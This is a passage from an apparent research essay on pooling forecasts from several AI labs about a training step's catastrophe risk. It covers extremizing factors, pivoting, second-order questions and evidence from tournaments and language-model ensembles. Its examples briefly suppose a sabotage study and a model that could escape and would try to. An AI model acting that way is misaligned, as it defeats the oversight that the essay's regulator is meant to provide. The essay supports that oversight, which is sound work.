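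Those factors assume that the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying state of the world. With a known prior and evidence that would settle the outcome, the right factor for two such experts is 2. So not knowing the prior brings the factor nearly down to 1, even before allowing for overlap. Chen and colleagues find that if the evidence can have any form of correlation, one can again do no better than always saying 50%. Their results give a limited reason to leave the labs' average nearly unchanged when the prior is unknown, because the worst cases that determine the weights have priors of 66% and 81%, and squared error gives little weight to the mistakes that matter for a small risk.

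*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows what a pooler can learn from many forecasts when she knows only that each forecaster is calibrated. In its example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. Another gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 for the rest. For both to be calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of days in the first and last thirds and never in the middle third. The correct probability is therefore zero on days when both say 1/3. When they disagree, it is 2/3, although their average is 1/2.

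The pooler can work this out without seeing whether it rained, as long as she knows how often each combination of forecasts occurs. Usually many answers are consistent with calibration, and Guo and colleagues then choose the action with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. This method would suit catastrophe estimates, which have no outcomes to learn from, but four reports about one step are a single combination, which isn't enough to show how often each combination occurs. A regulator could collect more combinations by asking the labs many routine questions, but she would have to assume that the labs are calibrated on the rare question too.

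Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, go further and build a forecaster that is itself calibrated and more informative than the ones it combines. Their method requires knowing the probability of every possible situation and how often each expert gives each report in it. A hospital with years of case files might have this information, but nobody has it for AI labs.

### What the wrong choice costs

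The log score reflects how serious a mistake about a small risk is better than squared error does. It penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the penalty is very large if she reported near-zero risk and the event occurs. The table gives the expected extra penalty for three pooled estimates in the four-lab example, compared with reporting the right probability. The last column uses the variant with a more alarming study and mostly reassuring internal results. The labs make the same reports in that variant, but the right answer is 3.2%.

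| Method | Pooled estimate | Loss if 7.6% is right | Loss if 3.2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of log-odds | 5.0% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Push of 1.5 from the 1% prior | 10.7% | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| Push of 1.5 from 50% | 1.2% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If 7.6% is right, the average is too low and extremizing away from the prior by a factor of 1.5 gives an estimate that is too high, with about the same loss. Extremizing away from 50% by the same factor leads to about thirteen times that loss. If 3.2% is right, extremizing from either baseline does worse than the average. A regulator who can't tell these cases apart could gain little and lose a good deal by extremizing by 1.5 from either baseline.

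The loss can be larger in practice, because a regulator has to approve or refuse the step. Suppose she refuses any step with a risk above 2%. The average and the push from the prior both lead her to refuse. The push from 50% gives 1.2%, so she approves a step whose actual risk is 7.6% and which no lab put below 3.9%. Pushing from 50% by any factor above 1.32 would put the estimate below her limit. The four-forecaster factors of 1.48 and 1.6 are both larger than that, so someone who took either from the robust literature and forgot about the baseline would make this mistake.

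### Averaging over the possibilities

A worst-case rule ignores how likely each pattern of evidence is. If the regulator has some idea of which patterns are likely, she can calculate the right answer under each and average the answers, weighting each answer by how probable she thinks its pattern is.

Suppose she has read the published study and agrees that it and the prior together support 4.3%. The answer is 4.3% if the labs' differences from that figure are noise, and 7.6% if they reflect independent evidence. If she considers these possibilities equally likely after seeing the reports, her pooled estimate is about 6.0%. She should average the probabilities instead of the log-odds because exactly one of the possibilities is true, and the chance of a catastrophe is the weighted average of its chances under each.

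The result is equivalent to a factor of 1.11 from the prior, or 2.3 from the common-evidence baseline. Both are well below the factors of 1.27 and 4 that would be right if she were sure that the differences were evidence. (If she hadn't read the study, her best estimate under noise would be close to the labs' average of 5.0%, and she couldn't calculate the 7.6% at all.)

An unlikely possibility can change the estimate a lot if it implies a high risk. If the labs had reached their estimates on entirely separate evidence, the right answer would be 88%. Giving this possibility a 5% weight, and splitting the rest equally as before, would raise the pooled estimate from 6.0% to 10.1%. Giving the same weight to a possibility in which the risk is practically zero would lower it only to 5.7%. The regulator should therefore be careful about which high-risk possibilities she includes. She can leave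 this one out because she knows that all four labs used the same study.

The choice between noise and independent evidence matters much less. The pooled estimate is 4.7% if she gives independent evidence a weight of 10%, and 7.3% if she gives it 90%. Both are more than twice her 2% limit.

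## Asking labs questions that separate shared from private evidence

The regulator has trouble mostly because she doesn't know what estimate the shared evidence alone supports. In the example with the published study, the same four reports should be pooled into an answer of 7.6% if that estimate is 4.3%, and 3.2% if it is 5.8%. She can often get that estimate from the labs by asking each a second-order question, which is a question about what the other labs will say.

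### One extra question

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* opens with an example of how much one such question can achieve. There are n experts and n+1 independent numbers, each with an average of zero and the same spread. Expert i sees a private number Xᵢ and a common number C that everyone sees. All of them have to forecast Y, the sum of all n+1 numbers. An expert expects zero from the numbers she can't see, so she reports

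$$Y_i = X_i + C$$

The reports alone are a poor guide to Y. As in the similar example from Neyman's thesis, the best fixed factor removes 64% of the prior's expected squared error with four experts, but only 4% with a hundred. No method of combining the forecasts guarantees an improvement on the prior that persists as the number of experts grows.

Now the pooler asks expert 1 to predict expert 2's report. Expert 1 knows that C is in it and expects zero from X₂, so her answer is

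$$Q = E[X_2 + C \mid X_1, C] = C$$

The pooler can subtract this from every report to recover the private numbers, and then add everything up once:

$$Y = Q + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i - (n-1)\,Q$$

Asking one expert to predict another's forecast makes it possible to separate shared from private news without error. Suppose four experts forecast how far next year's growth will depart from its historical average, and say −0.5, −0.8, −1.1 and −0.6 percentage points. Their average is −0.75. If expert 1 predicts that expert 2 will say −1.0, the shared news moves every forecast by −1.0, and the private news moves the four forecasts by +0.5, +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. The private news adds up to +1.0, which cancels the shared news, so the right forecast is zero, higher than all four experts' forecasts.

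### How many questions it takes

The paper's general model has one packet of evidence for every possible group of experts, so four labs hold 15 packets. The goal is to find the sum of all 15, and the right four questions are enough to recover it exactly.

Lab A gives its forecast. Lab B, without seeing that forecast, says how much higher or lower it expects the truth to be. B can work out which of its own evidence A also has. That shared evidence shifts B's expectations of the truth and of A's forecast equally, so B's answer reflects only what B knows and A doesn't. Lab C then says how much higher or lower it expects the truth to be than the sum of A's and B's answers, and lab D does the same for the sum of the first three. The total of all four answers counts each piece of evidence once, through the first lab that holds it.

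With fewer questions some error has to remain. If there are n experts and the pooler may ask only d questions, counting ordinary forecasts as questions too, the lowest error she can guarantee is

$$1-\frac{d}{n}$$

For four labs, the worst-case error, as a share of the prior's expected squared error, is 75% after one question, 50% after two, 25% after three and zero after four. The worst case is when all the evidence is private, because d questions can then reach the evidence of only d labs. The pooler's best strategy is to pick d labs at random and put the chained questions to them. Each question reduces the worst-case error by the same amount, so the first one or two are no more useful than the later ones.

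But the chained questions are hard to answer, because lab D has to think about what C expects of B's view of A. I doubt many corporate risk teams could do this reliably, and the paper counts such chains as a drawback. It therefore also studies simpler questions, in which an expert reasons about at most d experts and through at most d steps. The error stays close to 100% when d is well below the square root of n, and falls exponentially once d is well above it. With four labs, the square root is two, and "what will the other lab say?" is a question with two steps. For a handful of labs, the simplest second-order question therefore captures most of what is available.

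### Pivoting

Palley and Soll had earlier proposed a method for crowds that they call pivoting. Each person gives their own estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates.

In the earlier example of the model, four labs shared 30 trials with a rate of 10%. Each lab also had 10 private trials, and the rate across all 40 private trials was 20%. The labs' average estimate was 12.5%, but the right answer was 15.7%.

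A lab guessing at its rivals' estimates knows that three quarters of each one rests on the shared trials. It hasn't seen the rivals' private trials, so its best guess for those is its own estimate of the rate. Let w be the weight that a lab gives its private trials (here 1/4), s the rate in the shared information, and t̄ the average rate in the private trials. The average estimate f̄ and the average guess ḡ are then

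$$\bar f=(1-w)\,s+w\,\bar t,\qquad \bar g=(1-w)\,s+w\,\bar f$$

In the example ḡ is 10.6%, below the 12.5% that the labs actually report. The guesses lean further towards the shared information than the estimates do, and the gap between them shows where the shared information lies. Solving the two equations gives

$$s=\bar f-\frac{\bar f-\bar g}{1-w},\qquad \bar t=\bar f+\frac{\bar f-\bar g}{w}$$

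The gap is 1.875 points. Dividing it by 3/4 gives 2.5 points, which the pooler subtracts from the average to get the shared rate of 10%. Dividing it by 1/4 gives 7.5 points, which the pooler adds to the average to get the private rate of 20%. The pooler then weights the two rates by the number of trials behind them, 30 shared and 40 private, and gets 15.7%.

This requires knowing w, and the pooler usually doesn't. In a very large crowd the private trials swamp the shared ones, so the right answer is t̄, which lies 1/w gaps beyond the average. Since w cannot exceed 1, the right step is at least one gap. The minimal pivot takes exactly one:

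$$\hat\theta = \bar f + (\bar f-\bar g)$$

It gives 14.4% in the example. It is the cautious version because, in a large crowd, it moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, unless everybody's evidence is entirely private.

In a small group the right step is shorter, because the private trials no longer far outnumber the shared ones. By the same algebra, it is (n−1)/(1+(n−1)w) gaps, or 1.7 for the four labs here. For any four labs, it falls from about 3 gaps when w is near 0 to about 3/4 of a gap when w is near 1. The minimal pivot therefore overshoots only if the labs put more than two thirds of their weight on private evidence, which seems unlikely for companies that read the same literature.

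### The experiments

Palley and Soll tested pivoting on 72 biased coins. Participants watched some flips of a coin, predicted how many heads would come up in 100 more, and guessed what others would predict. In one setting, everyone saw a shared set of flips and a private set. In another, only some people had a private set. In a third, some people saw extra flips, and those people all saw the same extra flips. A second experiment repeated the coin task with smaller groups and different incentives, and a third had 49 people estimate the prices of ten groceries from pictures.

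*Neutral Pivoting* reanalyses these data and gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error). The coin errors are in heads per 100 flips. The last column shows a bolder version of the pivot, which takes two gaps instead of one.

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
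| Coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% when everyone had private evidence and by 16% when only some people did. In the third setting, which resembles a pool of labs where two or three have run a joint evaluation, the reduction was 8% and not statistically significant. The minimal pivot is a general-purpose version that isn't tailored to that setting. For estimates about groceries, where nobody controlled who knew what, it reduced the error by 7%.

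In the online companion to their paper, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most for coins with a true bias near 50% and less for coins near 0 or 100%. This is less encouraging for anyone estimating small risks. They attribute the difference to participants' tendency to shift both answers towards 50%.

### Variants

The neutral pivot, 3f̄ − 2ḡ, takes the largest fixed step that, in a large crowd, never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average. It had the lowest error of the seven methods compared in eight of twelve data sets, which covered coins, groceries, calorie counts, basketball results and trivia. In hindsight, the best step for each data set ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 gaps, and was larger than the neutral pivot's two gaps in nine of the twelve.

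Palley and Satopää give each judge a separate weight based on the judges' guesses about one another's estimates. A worked example on CRAN, the archive that distributes their software, has six judges whose estimates run from 50 to 374 and average 230. Their guesses about one another average 146. The minimal pivot would give 314, the neutral pivot 398, and the separate weights give 329. This approach could suit a pool in which one lab knows much more than the rest, but it has to set the weights from very few answers.

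Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, describes another variant, the surprising overshoot rule, which picks one of the crowd's own predictions. The pooler finds the share of guesses above the average prediction, then takes the prediction that the same share of the crowd exceeds. The rule did very well on the coins. But with four labs, that share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the rule has very few possible answers. It also can't return an answer above the highest report, which is where the right answer lies in the four-lab example.

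For yes-or-no events, Peker and Wilkening use the guesses to find a baseline, then extremize from it in log-odds. They plot each forecaster's guess about the others' forecasts against her own forecast and fit a straight line. Someone with no private evidence expects others to agree with her on average, so the baseline is the point on the line where the guess and the forecast are equal. They call this point the prior, but note that it can include a signal everyone has seen, in which case it is the common-evidence baseline. They tested the method on 910 tasks, such as judging science statements and the prices of artworks, with roughly 80 to 100 people on each. In the published version, they report that it improves calibration and needs no past data.

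### The four labs

In the four-lab example, a lab that knows the prior and the published study, but not the results of its rivals' internal tests, should predict that its rivals' estimates will average about 4.3%. If the study was the more alarming one, it should predict 5.8%. These predictions let the regulator tell apart two cases that previously looked identical.

On the log-odds scale, the minimal pivot is the same as extremizing from the common-evidence baseline with d = 2, and the neutral pivot is the same with d = 3. Giving full weight to four labs' private evidence requires d = 4.

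| | Less alarming study | More alarming study |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' guess about one another | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Average of the labs' log-odds | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Minimal pivot (d = 2) | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Neutral pivot (d = 3) | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Full weight (d = 4) | 7.6% | 3.2% |

Even the minimal pivot moves the estimate in the right direction in both columns, which no fixed push away from 50% or the 1% prior could do.

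The step from quantities to log-odds is only approximate. In the growth example, an expert could infer nothing about the others' private numbers from her own. But a lab that has found a warning sign thinks a catastrophe more likely, and so thinks it more likely that the other labs have found warning signs too. On the log-odds scale there is also an opposite effect, because a catastrophe is unlikely and the lab therefore expects its rivals' tests to be mostly reassuring, with a few large alarms.

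Both effects are tiny when private evidence moves the log-odds by 0.1 to 0.4, as in the example. Suppose instead that private evidence typically moves them by 1, and that one lab has reached 10%. That lab should predict that its rivals' probabilities will average 4.6%, which is close to the correct baseline of 4.3%. But if the regulator asked it to predict their average log-odds, its honest answer would correspond to 2.9%. Using 2.9% instead of 4.3% as the baseline, with d = 4, would more than triple the pooled odds. So she should ask for the average probability and convert it to log-odds herself.

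### Outside forecasters as the baseline

The regulator could also get the common-evidence estimate from people who have nothing else. She would give skilled forecasters the published literature, keep them away from the labs' estimates, and ask them the same question about the same planned step. If b is the panel's log-odds, each lab's departure from it is

$$L_i - b = t_i + \beta_i$$

where tᵢ is the lab's private evidence and βᵢ is its bias. Averaging the departures and multiplying by four restores the private evidence to full weight, but it also multiplies the labs' average bias by four. If all four labs report odds that are 18% too low, perhaps because they want permission to go ahead, a pooled estimate that should be 7.6% comes out at 3.6%.

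Error in the panel's estimate matters nearly as much, because the formula multiplies it by three. Existing panels suggest that this error could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

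Those forecasts are four years old and concern the whole century, so they can't serve as the baseline for one training experiment. But they give an idea of how far two serious panels can differ on mostly public evidence. With the labs' average at 5.0% and d = 4, a baseline of 2.1% would give a pooled estimate of 43%, and a baseline of 12% would give 0.3%. The regulator would be better off using the plain average than either of those estimates.

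Discussion doesn't reliably close the gap. The same institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work through their differences over several weeks. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. People who have seen the same arguments can evidently give very different "common-evidence estimates", so a panel's figure depends heavily on who sits on it.

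Labs may also share evidence that never reaches the public, for instance because staff move between them, and a panel would miss it. Suppose all four labs in the four-lab example knew about the sabotage study, but it was unpublished. The panel would stay at the 1% prior, the regulator would treat the whole difference between 1% and 5% as private evidence, and d = 4 would give her 88%. The second-order question avoids this error because each lab knows that its rivals have the study, so the labs' guesses about one another would still be about 4.3%.

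For this reason the two routes work better together. If the panel's estimate and the labs' guesses agree, the regulator has some reason to trust the baseline. If the guesses are well above the panel's estimate, either the labs share something that outsiders lack or the two groups read the public evidence differently, and she should find out which before she adjusts the estimate. She could also ask both groups a few dozen questions that will soon resolve. If the differences between the labs' answers and the panel's don't predict the outcomes, they are probably bias or noise.

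### Four respondents instead of a crowd

Most of the experiments had 50 to 100 people per question, enough for their random errors to largely cancel. When *Neutral Pivoting* drew smaller groups from the same data, the neutral pivot did badly in groups of about five because the averages it relies on were unstable.

Four labs have the same problem. If each lab's guess about the others is off by 0.3 in log-odds, the difference between 4.3% and 5.8%, the average guess is typically off by 0.15, and setting d = 4 triples that to 0.45. A pooled estimate that should be 7.6% could then easily land anywhere from 5.0% to 11.5%. The minimal pivot would range only from 5.0% to 6.6%. It makes only part of the correction but has a third of the error, which looks like a good trade with so few respondents.

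Second-order questions also have limits unrelated to noise. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, consider two experts who each recommend one of two actions and state the probability that the other will recommend the same action. If the experts' evidence can be correlated in any way, no rule guarantees a better result than always following the first expert, with or without these predictions. If their evidence is independent given the true state, the predictions can reduce the worst-case loss of a rule that always picks a definite action from 0.5 to 0.33, by letting it follow the expert who predicts her colleague better. A rule that may toss a coin when the experts disagree achieves 0.25 without the predictions, and adding them doesn't improve on that.

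This result is compatible with the zero error in the growth example because the assumptions differ. The growth example requires every piece of evidence to add an independent amount to the answer. Pan and colleagues allow findings that matter only in combination, such as one lab knowing that a model can escape and another knowing that it would try to. A lab can predict its rival's percentage perfectly and still not know what the two findings imply together.

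### Labs that already know the answer

The method relies on a lab not knowing what its rivals will report. If the labs have published their estimates, or their executives have given figures in interviews, a lab will repeat those figures as its guesses. The guesses will then average 5.0%, the same as the reports. With no gap between the two, the regulator will conclude that the labs have no private evidence.

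That mistake is mild, since she ends up with the plain average, but partial knowledge can do more damage. If the labs base their guesses on one another's figures from last year, before the study came out, those guesses might average 2%, and with d = 4 the pooled estimate would be about 47%.

To avoid this, the regulator should collect all the answers at once, before anyone publishes, and ask about a specific step on which no lab has taken a position. She can also ask each lab to predict the outside panel's estimate as well as its rivals'. The panel has only public evidence, so a lab that predicts its estimate well has in effect stated the public baseline, and she can check the prediction the same day. This question doesn't detect evidence that the labs share privately, so it can't replace the questions about rivals.

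### Incentives to misreport

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* models a pooler who pays each expert according to how close her forecast comes to the outcome and how close her guesses come to the other experts' answers. Honest answers are the only equilibrium in this model. Paying labs for their guesses is practical because the other labs' answers arrive immediately. Paying for the forecasts is impractical because a lab that correctly predicted a catastrophe would never collect the money. The guesses ultimately depend on the forecasts, so if the forecasts aren't honest, the guesses are only predictions of what other labs will choose to say.

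Giving private evidence full weight makes the pooled estimate more sensitive to dishonest reports. If one lab halves its reported odds, the pooled odds fall by 16% under the plain average of log-odds and by 50% with d = 4.

The labs can cheat more subtly with the second answer, by overstating how worried their rivals will be in order to lower the pooled estimate. If they all keep their own reports honest but guess 5.8% for one another instead of 4.3%, the pooled estimate falls from 7.6% to 3.2%. The regulator can't catch this by checking the guesses against the reports, because the reports average 5.0%, and 4.3% and 5.8% are equally far from that on the log-odds scale. Paying for accuracy wouldn't discourage the lie either, if the labs have coordinated or can foresee the average. An independent panel would help, because the labs' 5.8% would look odd if a panel that had read the same study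 said 4.3%.

Peker proposes rewarding each expert for the accuracy of the group's average instead of her own estimate, so that the experts do the extremizing themselves. An expert who expects the average to give too much weight to shared evidence then has a reason to exaggerate her private evidence.

Peker tested this with 321 students and biased coins. Each student saw ten shared flips and ten private ones, then joined a group of 5, 10 or 30 whose other members were computer players that repeated the shared result. If the shared flips suggested 60 heads in 100 and the private flips 70, her honest estimate would be 65. In a group of five, she should say 85 to bring the average to 65, because the other four players say 60. Students with an incentive to correct the group's average did exaggerate, by about 4 to 6 heads per 100 on average, while students paid for their own accuracy did not. Most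 of those who exaggerated did so by less than they should have.

The scheme looks unattractive for AI labs. With four labs, the one that believes the risk is 6.3% would have to announce 18%, and the one that believes it is 3.9% would have to announce 2.9%. A lab that wanted to hide a risk could defend any low figure as part of the procedure. The scheme would also still need a reward that depends on the outcome.

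### Evidence that only some labs share

Suppose labs 1 and 2 ran a joint evaluation that accounts for all of the 0.2 of private evidence from lab 2 and half of the 0.4 from lab 1. Their reports are the same as before, but 0.2 of the evidence behind them now appears twice. The evidence beyond the study therefore adds up to 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the right answer is 6.3% instead of 7.6%.

A regulator who reads the study herself and extremizes from a baseline of 4.3% with d = 4 still gets 7.6%. If she instead takes the baseline from the labs' guesses of their rivals' average estimate, she gets 6.9%. Labs 1 and 2 each know that one rival has the joint evaluation, so they guess a little higher, which raises the baseline and removes half of the double count.

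The same holds for any evidence that two or three of the four labs hold. When the pieces of evidence add up, this procedure counts such evidence one and a half times, and counts evidence held by one lab or by all four once. She can limit the error by moving the result a fifth of the way back towards the prior, which brings every weight to either 0.8 or 1.2. At most 4% of the prior's squared error then remains, however the labs share their evidence, compared with 36% for the best rule that uses their forecasts alone. But this adjustment adds a large error when she doesn't need it. In the original example, with no joint evaluation, it would move the correct 7.6% back to 5.1%.

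An easier option is to ask each lab to predict each rival's estimate separately. Lab 1 would predict 5.2% for lab 2 and 4.3% for labs 3 and 4, and lab 2 would also predict a higher figure for lab 1 than for the others. The regulator would see that the two labs have something in common beyond the published study, and could ask them what it is.

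## What forecasting data and experiments show

Anyone with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can measure how much extremizing helps without knowing who saw which evidence. The best-known record comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock led in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015.

### Superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues tested the Gaussian model on forecasts that 44 superforecasters made in the tournament's second year. The questions covered 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by April 2013, and 23 of the events happened. Between 17 and 34 people forecast each of the 123. For each event, the overlap-based rule estimated the forecasters' overlap from their forecasts, without using past outcomes, and extremized away from 50% accordingly.

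| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Giving every event the 19% base rate | 0.152 |
| Plain average of the probabilities | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 |
| Overlap-based rule | 0.123 |

The overlap-based rule beat the plain average by about 7%. Nearly half of that gain came from averaging on a different scale, which involves no extremizing. The remaining gain of 0.005 is small for 123 events. It would have vanished if the rule had given two events a 3% chance where the average log-odds gave 20%, and both had happened instead of not happening. Almost all of it came from better calibration, as one would expect if the superforecasters were simply underconfident.

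The finding closest to the labs' case is that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues explain this by the members' knowledge and their teamwork. Each member's forecast already uses nearly everything the team knows, so the forecasts converge near the answer that someone with all the evidence would give. This is an interpretation of the results through their model, and they did not test it by varying how much people collaborated. (The 44 superforecasters in the table did gain a little from extremizing, perhaps because they belonged to several teams that hadn't compared notes.)

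Labs fit only half of this description. They share a lot of evidence, but no lab holds most of what would settle whether a catastrophe will happen. In the Gaussian model, high overlap is enough to keep the appropriate amount of extremizing small, almost regardless of how much each lab knows. The labs' average may therefore need no extremizing even if it is far from the truth, whereas a superforecaster team's average needs none because it is already about as good as the evidence allows.

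### Factors fitted to outcomes

Most researchers choose the extremizing factor by trying many values on resolved questions and keeping the one with the best score. For the 2014 logit model, the factor that minimized the Brier score on geopolitical questions lay between 1.16 and 3.92, according to a forum summary, *Aggregating forecasts*. A factor of 1.16 would lower the four labs' average of 4.8% to 3.0%, and a factor of 3.92 would lower it to about 1 in 126,000.

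Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, used 462 of the project's questions, with about 500 forecasters on each. About a fifth of the events happened. They averaged the probabilities, converted the average to log-odds and fitted a straight line with a slope of about 3.4 to the outcomes. They tested the method by repeatedly fitting the line on nine tenths of the questions and scoring it on the remaining tenth. Extremizing lowered the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061 and beat the plain average on about 85% of the questions. On 500 true-or-false general-knowledge statements, the best slope was about 4.

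Private evidence probably explains only part of why these factors are so large. The fitted slope also corrects for uninformed volunteers who answered near 50% and for the compression caused by averaging probabilities. Both problems affect the labs' average log-odds much less, so a slope of 3.4 would be far too large for them.

Powell and colleagues also found that the more accurate methods made more extreme errors. A slope of 3.4 turns an average of 20% into 0.9%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error falls by 0.04, and if it does, the squared error rises by 0.34. Extremizing therefore lowers the average squared error as long as fewer than about one in ten such events happen. This works well over hundreds of questions about elections and troop movements, but less well for a regulator, who cares mostly about the rare case in which the event happens.

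Powell and colleagues mainly proposed giving more influence to a minority that disagrees strongly with the majority. They detect such a minority from the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the distribution of forecasts. Adding a skewness term lowered the Brier score further, to 0.046, because the minority in these data tended to be well informed. They suggest that useful information is often "lumpy", with a few people holding a decisive fact that the others lack.

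This matters for labs because ordinary extremizing can hide a warning from the one lab that has found something. Suppose three labs put the risk at 2% and the fourth puts it at 30%. The plain average is 9%, and extremizing with a slope of 3.4 lowers it to 0.04%, far below even the lowest report. Four reports are too few to show whether dissenting labs are usually right, so the regulator would do better to ask the fourth lab for its reasons.

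### The Metaculus test

A later test covered 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. It compared plain averages with averages extremized by a fitted factor and by Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case factor. The worst-case factor depends only on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 as that number grows. The test ran each method twice, once weighting recent forecasts more heavily, as Metaculus does, and once weighting all forecasts equally.

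| Method | Brier score, recent forecasts count more | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Fitted factor, from 50% | 0.111 (d = 1.55) | 0.126 (d = 1.50) |
| Worst-case factor, from 50% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Worst-case factor, from 36% | 0.106 | 0.120 |

The fitted factor had an advantage because it was chosen using the same questions it was scored on. The worst-case factor had no such advantage and did equally well when extremizing from 50%, which is fairly good evidence that extremizing helped on these questions. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more, lowering the score of the average log-odds by 0.014, almost three times as much as extremizing did.

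The best result, 0.106, came from pushing forecasts away from 36%. This again relies on hindsight, because 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known while they were open. Someone pooling forecasts at the time could have made a reasonable guess, since the running share mostly stayed between 28% and 37% as questions resolved, with a median of 31%. It is unclear how much of the improvement would have survived with that guess.

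It is also unclear why 36% worked better. It may have been closer to the forecasters' prior. But with a factor of 1.73, moving the baseline from 50% to 36% also raises every pooled estimate by 0.43 in log-odds, so 36% may have helped only because the estimates extremized from 50% were too low on average.

### When forecasters can see one another's numbers

A sceptic of extremizing on Metaculus objected that it makes less sense when the forecasts are public. Forecasters can then take each other's forecasts into account, so some of their evidence is no longer private by the time they report.

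In the two-headed coin example, a pooler needs to extremize less if one observer has seen the other's report. Suppose the first observer sees heads and reports 2/3. The second reads that report, sees heads on a separate flip and reports 4/5, which is the right pooled answer. To get that answer, a pooler would have to multiply the average log-odds of the two reports by 1.33. If the second observer hadn't seen the first report, both would have reported 2/3 and the factor would be 2. A pooler who used only the later report wouldn't need to extremize. Forecasters' use of earlier forecasts may be one reason why recent forecasts deserved more weight on Metaculus, although recent forecasts also reflect more recent news.

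The sceptic also repeatedly refitted the factor on the latest 100 resolved questions and applied it to the questions that followed. Over roughly 200 questions, this did only marginally better than the median or the average log-odds. Metaculus forecasters had gradually become less underconfident over the years, and a factor fitted to their old forecasts will overcorrect their newer ones.

Similarly, if labs publish their risk estimates and each adjusts its own after reading its rivals' reports, the regulator should extremize less than if they had made their estimates separately.

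### Pools of language models

When one language model makes several forecasts from the same documents, the forecasts share nearly all their evidence, but averaging them still helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of several independent runs was far more accurate than a single run, though the benefit levelled off after a handful of runs. The median and a trimmed average did about as well. One would expect this pattern if the runs differ by random error, which averaging removes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which taking the median of 30 answers from the same model helped weak models a lot but did not help the strongest ones.

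Language models may still need extremizing if they hedge towards 50%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested this by multiplying the log-odds of an ensemble's average forecast by 1.73, without fitting that factor to data. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also did worse on one coherence check, which is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The squared error on that check rose by 61%. A smaller factor might have helped, but the result shows that 1.73 is not a safe default for every pool.

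Other systems fit the adjustment to past outcomes. Peng and colleagues learn the weight of each model's log-odds from earlier forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a slope and an intercept, and warns that its accuracy estimates may be optimistic because forecasts of the same question from other dates can remain in the training data. It also tries a separate intercept, or baseline, for each of the nine question sources in a benchmark. Nobody could estimate such an intercept for AI catastrophes, because none of those questions has resolved.

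### Dividing the evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, controlled how much evidence forecasters shared. They took 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and collected up to 30 documents on each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all received the more relevant half of the documents, and each also received a share of the other half that the others didn't see. The copies made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

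| Arrangement | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half shared, half private, reasons exchanged | 0.178 |
| All evidence shared, reasons exchanged | 0.193 |
| Half shared, half private, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Half shared, half private, only numbers exchanged | 0.211 |

Dividing the evidence lowered the Brier score by about 8%, even though each copy saw only two thirds of the documents. The paper's headline gain of 12–18% is relative to other forecasting systems. Some of the 8% may be luck, because when Li and colleagues ran the divided arrangement three times, it averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is not clearly better than 0.193.

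The difference between exchanging reasons and exchanging numbers was larger. The copies gained nothing from seeing only one another's probabilities, presumably because they couldn't tell which documents each percentage was based on. A regulator who receives four percentages can't tell either. Letting the labs exchange their reasons could therefore improve the pooled estimate more than any choice of extremizing factor, but prolonged discussion can make forecasts less accurate. A third round of forecasts raised the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.196 as the copies moved towards a consensus.

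Li and colleagues pooled the final forecasts by weighting each copy's log-odds by their distance from 50%, on the theory that more extreme forecasts are based on stronger evidence. This beat equal weighting, which scored 0.196. The rule would be questionable for catastrophe estimates because it gives the most weight to the lab that reports the lowest risk. For the four labs, this lowers the pooled estimate from 4.8% to 4.2%. A lab that raised its estimate from 1% to 10% after finding strong evidence of danger would get the least weight.

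### Repeated evidence is not always a copy

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, show when a cautious regulator would be wrong to treat several labs' results on the same evaluation as one result. In their experiment, two sources each issue three reports on whether a statement is true, and every report is right 65% of the time. They vary the dependence between reports from the same source, measured by the correlation between one being right and another being right. A correlation of zero means the reports err independently, and a correlation of one means they are copies.

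When all three reports from a source agree, Bayes' rule gives the exact number of independent reports they are equivalent to. The last two columns apply these numbers to priors of 50% and 1%.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Result from a 50% prior | Result from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 6.1% |
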